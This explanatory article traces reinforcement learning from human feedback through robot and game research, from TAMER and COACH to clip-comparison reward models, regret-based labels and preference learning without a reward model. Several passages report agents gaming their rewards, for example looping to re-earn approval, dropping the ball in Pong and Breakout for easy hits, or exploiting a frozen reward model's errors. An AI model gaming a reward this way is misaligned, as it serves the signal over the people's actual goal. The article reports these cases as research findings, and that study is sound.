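# Learning from human feedback in robotics and games: how safety and user satisfaction are encoded, and what transfers to language models

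## What does it mean to train a robot or a game agent from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a machine by trial and error, using people's judgements of its behaviour instead of a score written by a programmer. A person watches a game character or a robot and indicates whether it did well, or which of two attempts was better, and an algorithm shifts the machine towards the behaviour the person favoured. The method is best known today from chatbots, but researchers developed much of it on video games, simulated bodies and small robots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces its modern form to two independent papers from 2011, which trained agents on comparisons instead of numerical rewards. The method got its name about ten years later.

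### Agents, policies and rewards

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a loop. At each step, an agent, the program that makes the decisions, observes the state of its surroundings and takes an action. The surroundings change, and the agent receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and is now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in a complete run, and a segment is a short continuous part of a trajectory.

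The usual formal model is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

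Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return, so the designer can specify the task only through the reward function. In Tetris, the reward can be the number of lines cleared. A reward for "clean the table" is harder to write, because the designer must decide whether a half-full glass is clutter and whether the robot may sweep everything onto the floor. Driving is also hard to specify, because several goals compete at every moment. *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) gives the example of staying on the road, avoiding obstacles and going fast.

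A reward that arrives only at the end of a long task gives the agent little to learn from, so designers add smaller rewards for intermediate steps, which often makes things worse. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that those steps usually accompany success but have no value in themselves, and that an agent may learn to collect the smaller rewards and neglect the task.

### A hot drink and a seated person

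Suppose a home robot has to carry a hot drink from the kitchen past a seated person to a side table. Its programmer awards 100 points for delivery and deducts 1 point for each second of travel and 50 for a spill. A wide, spill-free route around the chair takes 40 seconds and earns 60 points. Brushing past the person's elbow takes 15 seconds and earns 85 points, less 50 times the chance of a spill, so the elbow route scores higher on average whenever that chance is below one half. The programmer therefore raises the spill penalty to 5,000. If even the wide route now carries a 2 per cent risk of a spill, and the elbow route's risk is at least as high, every trip has a negative expected score and the robot does best by staying in the kitchen. A penalty in between may work, but the right number will change with the cup, the carpet and the person, and the score still doesn't account for whether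 the robot frightened anyone.

The person in the chair wants four things from the robot. Task success means that the drink arrives hot and unspilled. Physical safety means that the robot doesn't scald, bump or trip anyone. Social norms are the conventions that most people around the robot share, such as keeping a polite distance and not passing between two people who are talking. User satisfaction is how well the robot's behaviour suits this particular person, who may prefer it to move quickly or slowly.

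These wants conflict (a slow, courteous approach delivers a lukewarm drink), and they also differ in who or what can check them. Sensors can register a delivery, a collision or a spill, but people have to judge whether the robot passed someone rudely, and only the person being served can tell whether she liked it. Knox and Stone wrote in 2008 that, for agents that serve people, the correct policy sometimes depends on the preferences of the specific human. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar point about a household robot. However much training the robot has had, it must still learn from its new owners where things belong and which habits annoy them.

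### What people can tell a learner

People can respond to a robot in many ways, and each carries different information.

| Feedback | With the hot drink | What the learner can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | The person presses "good" or "bad" as the robot passes | How acceptable this stretch was, by a standard the person leaves unstated |
| Comparison | She watches two passes and picks one | Which is better, though not why |
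| Correction | Afterwards she redraws the path further from her chair | A better alternative close to what the robot did |
| Intervention | She stops the robot or takes over the controls midway | Something was going wrong; a takeover also shows what to do instead |
| Demonstration | She steers the robot through a good pass herself | One acceptable trajectory, without the reasons for it |
| Stated reason | She says "too close to my arm" | Which feature of the behaviour mattered |

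Kaufmann and colleagues list several problems with demonstrations, which look like the richest form of feedback and have a long history in robotics. Many different reward functions can explain the same demonstration. Someone must be able to perform the task well, the learner struggles to surpass that person, and people often don't act the way they want a machine to act. Judging a performance takes less skill than demonstrating one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, compare the human trainer to a sports coach, who usually can't match the athlete's performance but can still improve it. Kaufmann's group does not count learning purely from demonstrations as RLHF, because people usually record demonstrations in advance rather than in response to what the agent does. Many RLHF systems still start from demonstrations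 and refine the result with judgements.

Comparisons are easier to make consistently than ratings, but they give a learner less information. A person who rates one pass at a time has to keep a steady standard in mind, while a person who compares two passes can judge each against the other. A single choice between two passes carries very little information, though, so a learner can easily credit the wrong feature. If the passes she preferred were all both slower and wider, the learner can't tell from those choices alone which of the two she cared about, but stating her reason would settle it.

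A learner can interpret corrections and interventions in more than one way. It can copy a corrected path as if it were a demonstration, or take it as evidence that the person prefers it to the original. In *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) suggest treating a blocked action as strong negative feedback. People also give feedback without meaning to. A flinch as a robot carries a cup past may reflect a person's reaction more accurately than a button press, but it is harder for a program to learn from.

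### TAMER: predicting the trainer's approval

The obvious way to train a robot from a person's approval, giving an ordinary reinforcement learner each button press as reward, tends to go wrong. A robot that earns a point each time it slows down near a chair can earn more by backing away and slowing down near it again. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, note that earlier studies had often run into such loops.

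In Knox and Stone's framework TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a trainer watches the agent and presses one key for praise and another for blame. A supervised-learning algorithm fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts what the trainer would press after action a in state s, and the agent takes the action with the highest predicted approval. The agent does not add up approval over future steps, because a good trainer has already considered an action's consequences. For example, someone who blames a badly placed Tetris piece is thinking of the gap it will leave. If the trainer presses neither key, the model stays the same, since the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Surveys have disagreed about whether to call the modelled quantity a reward or a value, meaning a forecast of how things will go. Zhang and colleagues classed it as a reward in 2019 and as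 a value two years later.

In Knox and Stone's *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (2009), human feedback helped agents learn Tetris quickly but did not make their final play especially good. Nine people, some of whom could not program, trained the agents. The instructions gave non-specialists about ten minutes to practice and fifteen for the experiment. By the third game, the agents cleared an average of about 66 lines a game, while the fastest program that learned from the score needed about 120 games to reach 50. Slower methods eventually did much better, and one reached more than 586,000 lines after 3,000 games. Most of the human trainers had stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve the agent any more.

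The other test was Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to reach the top. The car acts about every 150 milliseconds, faster than a person can respond, so the algorithm spread the credit for each press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. Nineteen people each trained an agent, and over twenty episodes these agents scored higher on average than two tuned versions of Sarsa, a standard algorithm that learns from the score. But the agents of the five weakest trainers did somewhat worse than one of the Sarsa versions.

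### COACH: feedback as a comment on the current policy

TAMER works best if a trainer's response to a given action stays the same over time. Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so they chose learning algorithms that could adapt to changing feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this suspicion by asking online participants to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square quickly without stepping on green ones. The dog's first two runs were bad, middling or good, depending on the group. On the third run, every dog took the middling route, which avoids the green squares but wastes steps. Participants gave feedback on a scale from −50 to 50. For the first step of the third run, the average was +9.8 among those whose dog had been bad, −18.3 among those whose dog had been middling, and −10.8 among those whose dog had been good.

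The user of the robot with the hot drink, for example, may praise a brisk pass in the first week because it improves on a reckless one, then scold the robot for the same pass a month later. An algorithm that averages the two responses will score the pass as neutral, as if she did not care about it.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore treat feedback as an estimate of the advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

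A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the expected return from state s under the current policy, and Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a first and follows the current policy afterwards. The advantage measures how much better an action is than what the agent would normally do. Once the agent always takes that action, V catches up with Q and the advantage falls to zero, which fits the way trainers taper off their praise. The resulting algorithm, COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"), needs no model of the trainer. Each press changes the policy's parameters θ directly:

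θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a | s)

where f is the feedback, π(a | s) the probability that the policy gives to the action and α a step size. Praise makes the recent action more likely and blame makes it less so.

The group tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds from camera features that the trainer could not see. With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a ball or moving back and forth between two objects, in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned only the three simplest and tended to forget. After a burst of rewards had taught the TAMER robot to stay still whenever the ball was in view, a single, weaker reward for staying still made it drive off, because the weaker reward lowered the approval that the model predicted. One of the researchers did the training and the results are qualitative, so the comparison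 is more useful for showing this mechanism than for measuring the difference between the methods. Although the "C" in COACH stands for "convergent", the 2017 argument supports convergence only to a local optimum. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback is advantage feedback, and proposed a variant that they proved converges.

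### Comparing trajectories

Another response to shifting standards is to replace ratings with comparisons, which the earliest methods did in quite different ways. In one of the 2011 papers, Weiwei Cheng, Johannes Fürnkranz and colleagues ranked the actions open to an agent in a given state. According to *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012), the program tried each action, followed the current policy to the end of the run, and ordered the actions by the results. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli note in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries* that this involved no interaction with an expert and relied on a known reward function. The preferences were therefore computed from that function, and the program did not yet learn what a person wanted.

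Akrour's group started from swarm robotics, where the goal concerns the whole swarm. No one knows what reward a single robot should get or can demonstrate its part, but an expert can judge the outcome. In APRIL, the robot shows a behaviour and the expert ranks it against the best so far. The algorithm describes each trajectory by the share of time the robot spent in various combinations of sensor and motor readings, and fits a weighted sum of those shares to the rankings. It then chooses the next behaviour to show by estimating how much the expert's answer would help. On Mountain Car and a simulated cancer-treatment problem, APRIL needed about fifteen rankings to match a method that began from an expert's demonstration.

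Wilson and colleagues argued that judging whole trajectories is too demanding for the expert. They instead showed her pairs of snippets, often just ten steps long, that began from the same state. They assumed she would prefer the snippet closer to what her own ideal policy would have done, but would make more mistakes when the two were hard to tell apart. Choosing the pairs carefully could save her a lot of work. In Mountain Car, 50 selected pairs did as well as more than 500 random ones, although selection helped only slightly on two of the four test problems.

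No human answered a query in either of these studies. Akrour and colleagues used what are now called synthetic labels, preferences that a program computes from a known score, and Wilson's automated expert based its answers on a hidden, hand-designed policy. Both studies therefore reduced the number of queries needed from an ideal judge, and a tired or undecided person may need to answer more.

Wilson's method inferred a policy directly. Other researchers used comparisons to fit a reward model, a function trained to predict how good people will find a piece of behaviour, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning on its output. This lets researchers test the reward model separately, and the agent can keep practising on runs that no one has labelled. Later in 2017, researchers combined this approach with deep neural networks in an experiment with short video clips.

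### Why games and simulated robots

Almost all of this work took place in games or simulators, for two reasons. First, a game has a true score. Knox and Stone told their trainers to aim for it, hid it from the agent and used it afterwards to measure what the agent had learned. Wilson's group likewise kept the reward for evaluation only. Without such a score, an experimenter can check a learned reward only by asking more people. Second, mistakes in a simulator do no physical damage, and trials are easy to repeat. A simulated bicycle can fall over thousands of times, and Akrour's group could average its results over 101 independent runs, which would be impractical with a physical robot and a human volunteer. With deep learning, the standard test beds became Atari video games and MuJoCo, a physics simulator for jointed bodies.

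For the robot with the hot drink, a simulator can count deliveries, spills and collisions, but not rudeness. Researchers can use these counts to check a learned reward for task success and, within the limits of the simulator's physics, for safety. Metz and colleagues add that where a judgement is subjective and perhaps inconsistent, a true reward may not exist, which would leave researchers with nothing to hide from the agent and later compare with the learned reward.

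## How is a reward function learned from comparisons of short clips?

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, combined comparisons with deep neural networks. The researchers wanted to make human feedback practical. An agent may need thousands of hours of play to learn an Atari game well, which is too much for people to rate in full. They therefore asked people to judge less than 1 per cent of what the agent did, and trained a reward model on those judgements to supply the reward for the rest.

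### Three processes that run side by side

Three processes run asynchronously. In the first, the agent plays, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the total reward that the reward model predicts. In the second, a program shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, and the person picks the better clip in each pair. In the third, supervised learning fits the reward model to the choices collected so far, and the agent continues with the updated reward.

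Each clip lasted one to two seconds, and people took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair. They could also call a tie, which counted as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", in which case the program dropped the pair. Christiano's group, unlike Wilson's, did not assume it could start both clips from the same state, so one clip might show a robot in mid-stride and the other might show it on its back.

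Comparisons continued throughout training, because a reward model fitted only to early behaviour inaccurately scores what the agent does later. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the comparisons showed clips from an untrained policy, and the rest became less frequent as training went on.

### From a choice to a number

A choice between two clips doesn't put a number on either. To get numbers, Christiano's group assumed that every moment has a hidden reward r̂(o, a), which depends on the observation o and the action a, and that a person tends to choose the clip whose rewards add up to more. If S₁ and S₂ are the totals for the two clips, the probability that she prefers clip 1 is

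P(1 ≻ 2) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S₁ − S₂)))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Chess uses a similar model, in which the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other.

Suppose the home robot with the hot drink has produced two clips. In clip 1 it passes the chair at arm's length, and the predicted rewards add up to 2.0. In clip 2 it passes closer and faster, and they add up to 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that the person chooses clip 1 is 1 / (1 + e^−0.8) = 0.69.

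Training compares that prediction with her actual choice by means of the cross-entropy loss, added up over all the labelled pairs:

loss = −[μ₁ log P(1 ≻ 2) + μ₂ log P(2 ≻ 1)]

Here μ₁ is 1 if she chose clip 1, 0 if she chose clip 2 and ½ for a tie, and μ₂ is 1 − μ₁. The loss is 0.37 if she picks clip 1 and 1.17 if she picks clip 2. Each label moves the two totals apart or together in proportion to the prediction error, so a surprising answer changes them more than an expected one. With a step size of 0.5, picking clip 1 moves the totals to about 2.16 and 1.04 and raises the predicted probability from 0.69 to 0.75. Picking clip 2 moves them to about 1.66 and 1.54 and lowers the probability to 0.53.

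These figures come from treating each total as something training can set directly. In practice, training changes a network's weights, so each label also alters the predictions for similar moments in clips that nobody has judged. It takes many pairs to separate the good moments of a clip from the bad ones.

People also sometimes press the wrong key, even when the answer is obvious. Christiano's group assumed that a person answers at random 10 per cent of the time, which changes the predicted probability from P to 0.9P + 0.05. In the example, this lowers 0.69 to 0.67. The correction matters much more when the clips' total rewards are far apart. With a gap of 8, the uncorrected formula gives the worse clip a 0.03 per cent chance of being chosen, so a single mistaken choice of that clip pulls the totals together with almost full force. The corrected formula gives it a 5 per cent chance, and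 the same mistake has less than a hundredth of the effect.

The predictions depend only on the difference between the two clips' total rewards, so if the clips are the same length, adding the same amount to every reward changes none of the predictions. This means the comparisons can't determine the reward's zero point. The researchers therefore shifted and scaled the predicted rewards to have an average of zero and a constant spread before the agent used them.

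The researchers also trained three reward networks, each on a different random resample of the labels, and averaged the results. To choose which pairs of clips to show the person, the program drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three networks' predictions varied most. For example, if the networks put the probability that the person would prefer the first clip at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, that pair would be chosen over one that all three put at 0.5. The researchers called this method a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

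### What the agents learned

Christiano's group tested the method mainly on tasks with a hidden true score, and blacked out the score display in the Atari games. They also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell over or a player died, because the ending would have given the agent a hint about the task. Contractors who were unfamiliar with the algorithm provided most of the human labels, working from a short description of each task. Labeling each task took them between 30 minutes and five hours. The researchers also trained agents on synthetic labels for comparison.

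On eight simulated robot tasks, training with 700 human labels came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Human labels ranged from half as useful as synthetic labels to equally useful, depending on the task. Ant, a four-legged robot, did markedly better with human labels, apparently because the instructions told people to put standing upright first. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less useful. With 1,400 synthetic labels, agents did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggested that the learned reward gives credit for behaviour that usually leads to a high score, so the agent gets useful feedback sooner. Each human result comes from a single training run, and one of the researchers labelled two of the eight tasks, so small differences between human and synthetic labels don't mean much.

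The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels each. With synthetic labels, agents matched or nearly matched training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong, caught up slowly in Seaquest and Qbert, and never caught up in Space Invaders and Breakout. On most games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 per cent fewer synthetic labels. The researchers suggested that this might be due to labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors who labelled the same run, or an uneven pace of work that concentrated the labels in a small part of the game.

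Qbert and Enduro were the exceptions. In Qbert, the player hops around a stack of blocks to change their colours. The agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In Enduro, a driving game, the player has to overtake other cars. An agent that starts by acting at random rarely overtakes anything, so it has little score to learn from. People rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels did better than one trained with the same kind of algorithm on the real score.

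The researchers then taught behaviours that had no score. Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. Another robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and a car in Enduro learned to stay level with the traffic from about 1,300. The researchers made these comparisons themselves and judged the results by watching.

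In tests that removed one part of the method at a time, the robots learned much less from the same number of labels when people judged single frames instead of clips. Longer clips helped more per clip but less per frame. People needed a moment to understand even very short clips, but for longer ones, judging time increased steadily with length. The researchers therefore tried to use the shortest clips for which judging time followed this steady increase.

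The researchers also compared learning from choices with learning from scores. For the scores, the program gave the reward model the exact total reward of each clip, which is more information than a choice contains. Choices still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because rewards varied so widely in size that a network had trouble predicting them. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither method was consistently better. Because the labels were synthetic, the test doesn't reflect the researchers' main reason for using comparisons, which was that people compare clips more consistently than they score them.

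### What does a label mean?

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argued against the method's assumption that people compare clips by adding up the reward within each one. Suppose the robot with the hot drink loses 1 point for every second until it delivers. One two-second clip shows it heading for the table, and another shows it heading away. Both clips total −2, so the summed-reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either, although almost anyone would choose the one where the robot heads for the table.

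Knox's group proposed that people judge a clip by its regret, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one available:

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −Σ A*(s, a)

V*, Q* and A* are the value, action value and advantage under the best possible policy, whereas COACH measures the advantage against the agent's current policy. A robot that always takes the best action has a regret of zero. Each second spent driving away from the table wastes that second and another to make up the lost ground, so the clip of the robot driving away has a regret of 4. With regret in the same logistic formula, the clip that heads for the table has a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−4) = 0.98 of being preferred.

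Judging clips by regret also removes the effect of luck. If the robot cuts past the person's elbow and happens not to spill anything, the clip has a high total reward, but the decision was still bad.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the rater's own. Labels based on summed reward may not identify one. Adding a constant to every reward changes none of the predicted choices, so rewards of −1 and +1 per step fit the same labels equally well. In a task that ends at a goal, a reward of −1 per step makes an agent hurry to the goal, while +1 makes it stay away forever. Christiano's group avoided this problem by removing early endings from their tasks.

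Gambles can cause a similar failure. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. A rater who always picks the clip with the higher total ranks a win above safety and safety above a loss, whether the prize is 9 or 11. On average, the gamble beats the safe action only if the prize is 11, but her labels don't show which prize is on offer unless she sometimes errs, and errs more often when the totals are close.

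Knox's group tested which model fits people better by teaching online workers a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with the rewards expressed in dollars, and asking them to compare short routes. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the group had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model gave a typical choice a probability of about 57 per cent, against 54 per cent for summed reward and 50 per cent for a coin toss. Regret therefore fits better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The regret model also produced a near-optimal policy more often when trained on small sets of labels, though both models always produced one with large sets.

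If people judge by regret, it is surprising that Christiano's method works as well as it does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offered an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. A network fitted to labels based on regret learns an approximation of A*, which the system then uses as if it were a reward. If the approximation were exact, this would do no harm. The best action in every state would earn 0 and every other action less than 0, so the best policies would stay the same and the agent would learn immediately whether each action was good. But errors in the approximation can do harm. If they give a loop of actions a positive total reward, the agent gains by repeating it.

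The Enduro result fits this explanation, since people gave credit for approaching a car before the score changed. But regret has its own weakness, because a rater may not know the best action. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) therefore suggest that people combine the reward they see in the clip with a rough guess at how well the same agent would do after it ends.

People can also learn to judge by a particular standard. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed some participants the summed reward or regret of each clip, trained others to judge by one of these measures, and for others changed only the wording of the question. Both showing the numbers and training brought people's choices close to the intended model, but the training did not carry over to a new task. Rewording the question had a significant effect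 only in some cases. The researchers also distinguished regret from a third model, the change in expected return, which scores a clip by its reward plus any improvement in the robot's expected future reward. These two models could not be distinguished in the 2022 delivery game, because nothing in it happened by chance.

| What the rater weighs | Two clips with equal reward, one heading for the goal | A reckless move that pays off |
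|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | No preference | In its favour |
| Regret | The one heading for the goal | Against it |
| Change in expected return | The one heading for the goal | In its favour |
| Reward plus a guess at what this agent does next (Assmus and colleagues) | The one heading for the goal | In its favour |

Christiano's group told their contractors to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip", which is close to asking them to compare the clips' summed rewards. Part of the dispute over what labels mean may therefore come from what researchers ask labelers to judge.

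### Training a policy without a reward model

If labels reflect regret, a system can learn the policy from them directly. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an agent earns a bonus for keeping its choices varied. In that setting, the best policy π* and the advantage are two forms of the same quantity:

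A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

where α sets the size of the bonus. Replacing the advantage in the regret model with the policy's own log-probabilities gives

P(1 ≻ 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(L₁ − L₂))), where L = Σ γᵗ α log π(a | s) over the clip

Training with the same cross-entropy loss as before makes the actions in the preferred clip more likely relative to those in the rejected one. For a one-step clip with α = 1, a policy that gives the preferred action a probability of 0.4 and the rejected action 0.2 assigns the label a probability of 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 0.67. This method needs no reward model, value estimates or trial and error. Direct preference optimisation, a widely used method for language models, is the special case in which each clip is one step long and both clips start from the same state.

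Many policies fit a limited set of labels equally well, including some that favour actions that don't appear in the recorded clips. Hejna's group gave the rejected clips less weight in the formula, which favours policies that stay close to the recorded behaviour.

Contrastive Preference Learning was tested on six tasks for a simulated robot arm. The recordings came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled them according to regret. With a list of positions as input and each clip used in only one comparison, the method beat earlier ones on five of the six tasks. With images as input, it did about as well on most tasks as its main rival, which learned a reward first. It also had 2.1 million parameters to the rival's 9.6 million, and trained in 10.2 hours instead of 16.5. However, the labels exactly followed the model of preference that the method assumes, so these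 results don't show that it works with human preferences.

Hejna and colleagues also tested their method with 100 or 500 human labels on each of four sets of recordings of simulated walking and hopping robots. On one hopping set, their method scored 109, while two methods that learn a reward scored 89 and 87. On one walking set, it scored 48, while the other two scored 72 and 77. The researchers suspect that the walking labels didn't follow regret, because one person gave them by following preset rules. The method also requires a known discount factor, and the 2023 version learned only from recordings. Without a reward model, it can't score new behaviour.

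More recent methods let the agent keep practising. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, also read preferences from the policy's own probabilities, and turn numerical rewards into extra preferences when they are available. On six simulated control tasks, their agent matched or beat a standard algorithm that learns from the reward. Assmus and colleagues' method collects new clips as the policy changes and accepts pairs that start in different states. In simulated robot control and language-model training, it beat other methods without a reward model in most settings, and its lead grew with task length. It performed worse when clips were too short or too long.

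### Learning more from fewer labels

In 2017, Christiano's group estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while the computing for an Atari run cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would soon bring little benefit. The calculation is different if the rater is a doctor, or if a user has to answer 700 questions about her own robot.

In the first minutes of training, an agent mostly twitches and falls over, and comparing one fall with another provides little information. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the agent explore by itself before anyone judges it. Its only reward at this stage is the distance between its current state and the most similar states it has already visited, which pushes it to try new things. As a result, the first clips people see show a variety of movements.

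The other change let the agent reuse past experience. Christiano's agents learned only from recent behaviour, partly because stored rewards go out of date whenever the reward model changes. PEBBLE recalculates all stored rewards after every update to the reward model. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 synthetic labels matched the same algorithm trained on the true reward. A version of Christiano's method, even with 2,100 labels, performed worse than its own underlying algorithm trained on the true reward.

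Lee and colleagues also taught Hopper a backflip from 50 human comparisons, while Christiano's group had used 900. In both cases the researchers gave the comparisons themselves and judged the flips by eye, so the two numbers are only roughly comparable. Choosing pairs on which the reward models disagreed, or whose outcome was most uncertain, helped with a four-legged robot but not with the simpler tasks.

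Later work has tried to reduce the need for human feedback in other ways. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) describes successors to *PEBBLE* that ask about behaviour close to the current policy, filter out labels that look wrong, or learn from ties. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (2026) describes a system that gets cheap but unreliable labels from a model trained on images and text, and asks a person or a larger model only about selected pairs.

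A better interface can also make better use of a person's time. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents an interface that arranges the agent's recent behaviours in a circular chart, with similar ones next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches the clips and says which group is better. The program turns this answer into as many pairs as there are clips in the larger group. Using every possible pair had often left the agents stuck with mediocre behaviour.

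With simulated raters on six tasks, agents trained on group comparisons scored 69 per cent higher on average than agents trained on single pairs. Part of the gain came from having more labels, an average of 690 instead of 400. When the researchers fixed the number of labels, the advantage shrank and was no longer statistically significant. The simulated raters also chose their groups using the true rewards, which real raters can only estimate by watching.

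Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning then trained Hopper with both interfaces, for 21 minutes each. Comparing groups produced 87 per cent more labels than comparing single pairs, and 10.8 per cent of the labels contradicted the true reward, against 12.8 per cent for single pairs. Agents trained with the group interface scored 61 per cent higher on average, but with so few participants the difference was not statistically significant. The Finnish Center for Artificial Intelligence's news item *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training* reports this as a "60%" improvement and mentions the small number of test subjects. Participants found the group interface more efficient and useful, but harder to use. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend it for fewer than 200 behaviours per round and for users who are well trained and able to concentrate.

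## What has human feedback taught game-playing agents, beyond winning?

Hopper's backflip had no score, so people had to teach it by comparing clips. Game scores also leave out many other things that players and designers want from an agent. A teammate should do what a player asks, a rival should race fairly, and a character should move like a person or fight in the style a player has chosen.

People's judgements can help train, tune or test a game-playing agent. In training, a reward model learns from the judgements and the agent learns from the reward model. In tuning, a designer or player watches the agent and changes a reward or setting by hand. In testing, people judge the agent only after training is over. Only the first use shows that an agent can learn a hard-to-define goal from people's judgements.

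### What demonstrations add to preferences in Atari

In some games, an agent never gets beyond the clumsy early play that makes comparing clips uninformative. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must get past several hazards to score any points, and an agent that starts by acting at random almost never does. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, therefore gave each agent an expert's play to copy first. A game tester recorded three to nine episodes for each of nine games. The agent learned to value the tester's action above every other action by a fixed margin. It then practised on a learned reward while new comparisons of 1.7-second clips came in, and it kept the recordings in memory throughout.

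In one version, a program made extra labels by pairing clips of the agent's early play with clips from the expert's recordings and marking the expert's as better. The scores below come from that version, which also used 6,800 requested labels per game, all of them synthetic.

| Game | Expert's average score | Agent with learned reward | Same algorithm with true score | Effect of demonstrations on preference learning |
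|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 | Little |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 | Little |
| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 | Harmful |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 | Large gain |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 | No progress without them |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 | Little |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 | No progress without them |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 | Large gain |
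| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 | Little, possibly harmful |

Demonstrations helped most where exploration is hard. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single episode, was enough to improve results significantly. Demonstrations also took little time to record. The five Montezuma's Revenge episodes come to about 20 minutes of play, while 6,800 comparisons take about nine hours at the group's estimate of 750 an hour.

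Preferences improved on imitation in every game except Private Eye, where they made the agent much worse unless the program added its automatic labels. They also let an agent surpass a weak teacher. The tester drove poorly in Enduro, so copying him limited the agent's performance. In Breakout, he never used the trick of tunnelling behind the wall, so the automatic labels made the agent worse.

Ibarz's group also used the method to train the agent on contractors' comparisons of the clips. The contractors' labels gave better results than synthetic ones only in Beamrider, and clearly worse results in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5 and 10 per cent of the contractors' labels were wrong, but that much noise made little difference in most games. In other Atari experiments, people blocked disastrous moves as they happened.

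The contractors also wanted something different from the score. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes did well to drop the ball and collect an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge they punished deaths, which the game's score does not, and the agent became passive. The reward model had learned the contractors' idea of good play, with consequences they hadn't foreseen. (New agents trained on a frozen copy of a reward model also learned to exploit its errors, which continued labelling can correct.)

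### Tasks that only people can judge

Atari has another drawback as a test of learning from people, because the games themselves give away what to do. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal*, point out that a player who fails to make progress usually gets stuck or dies, so even an agent driven only by curiosity tends to score well. They proposed a contest in Minecraft, an open-ended building game where players pursue all sorts of goals. The contest, MineRL BASALT, ran in 2021 and 2022 with four tasks and no reward function for any of them:

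- find a cave
- make a beautiful waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and fill it with animals of one kind
- build a new house in the style of the village

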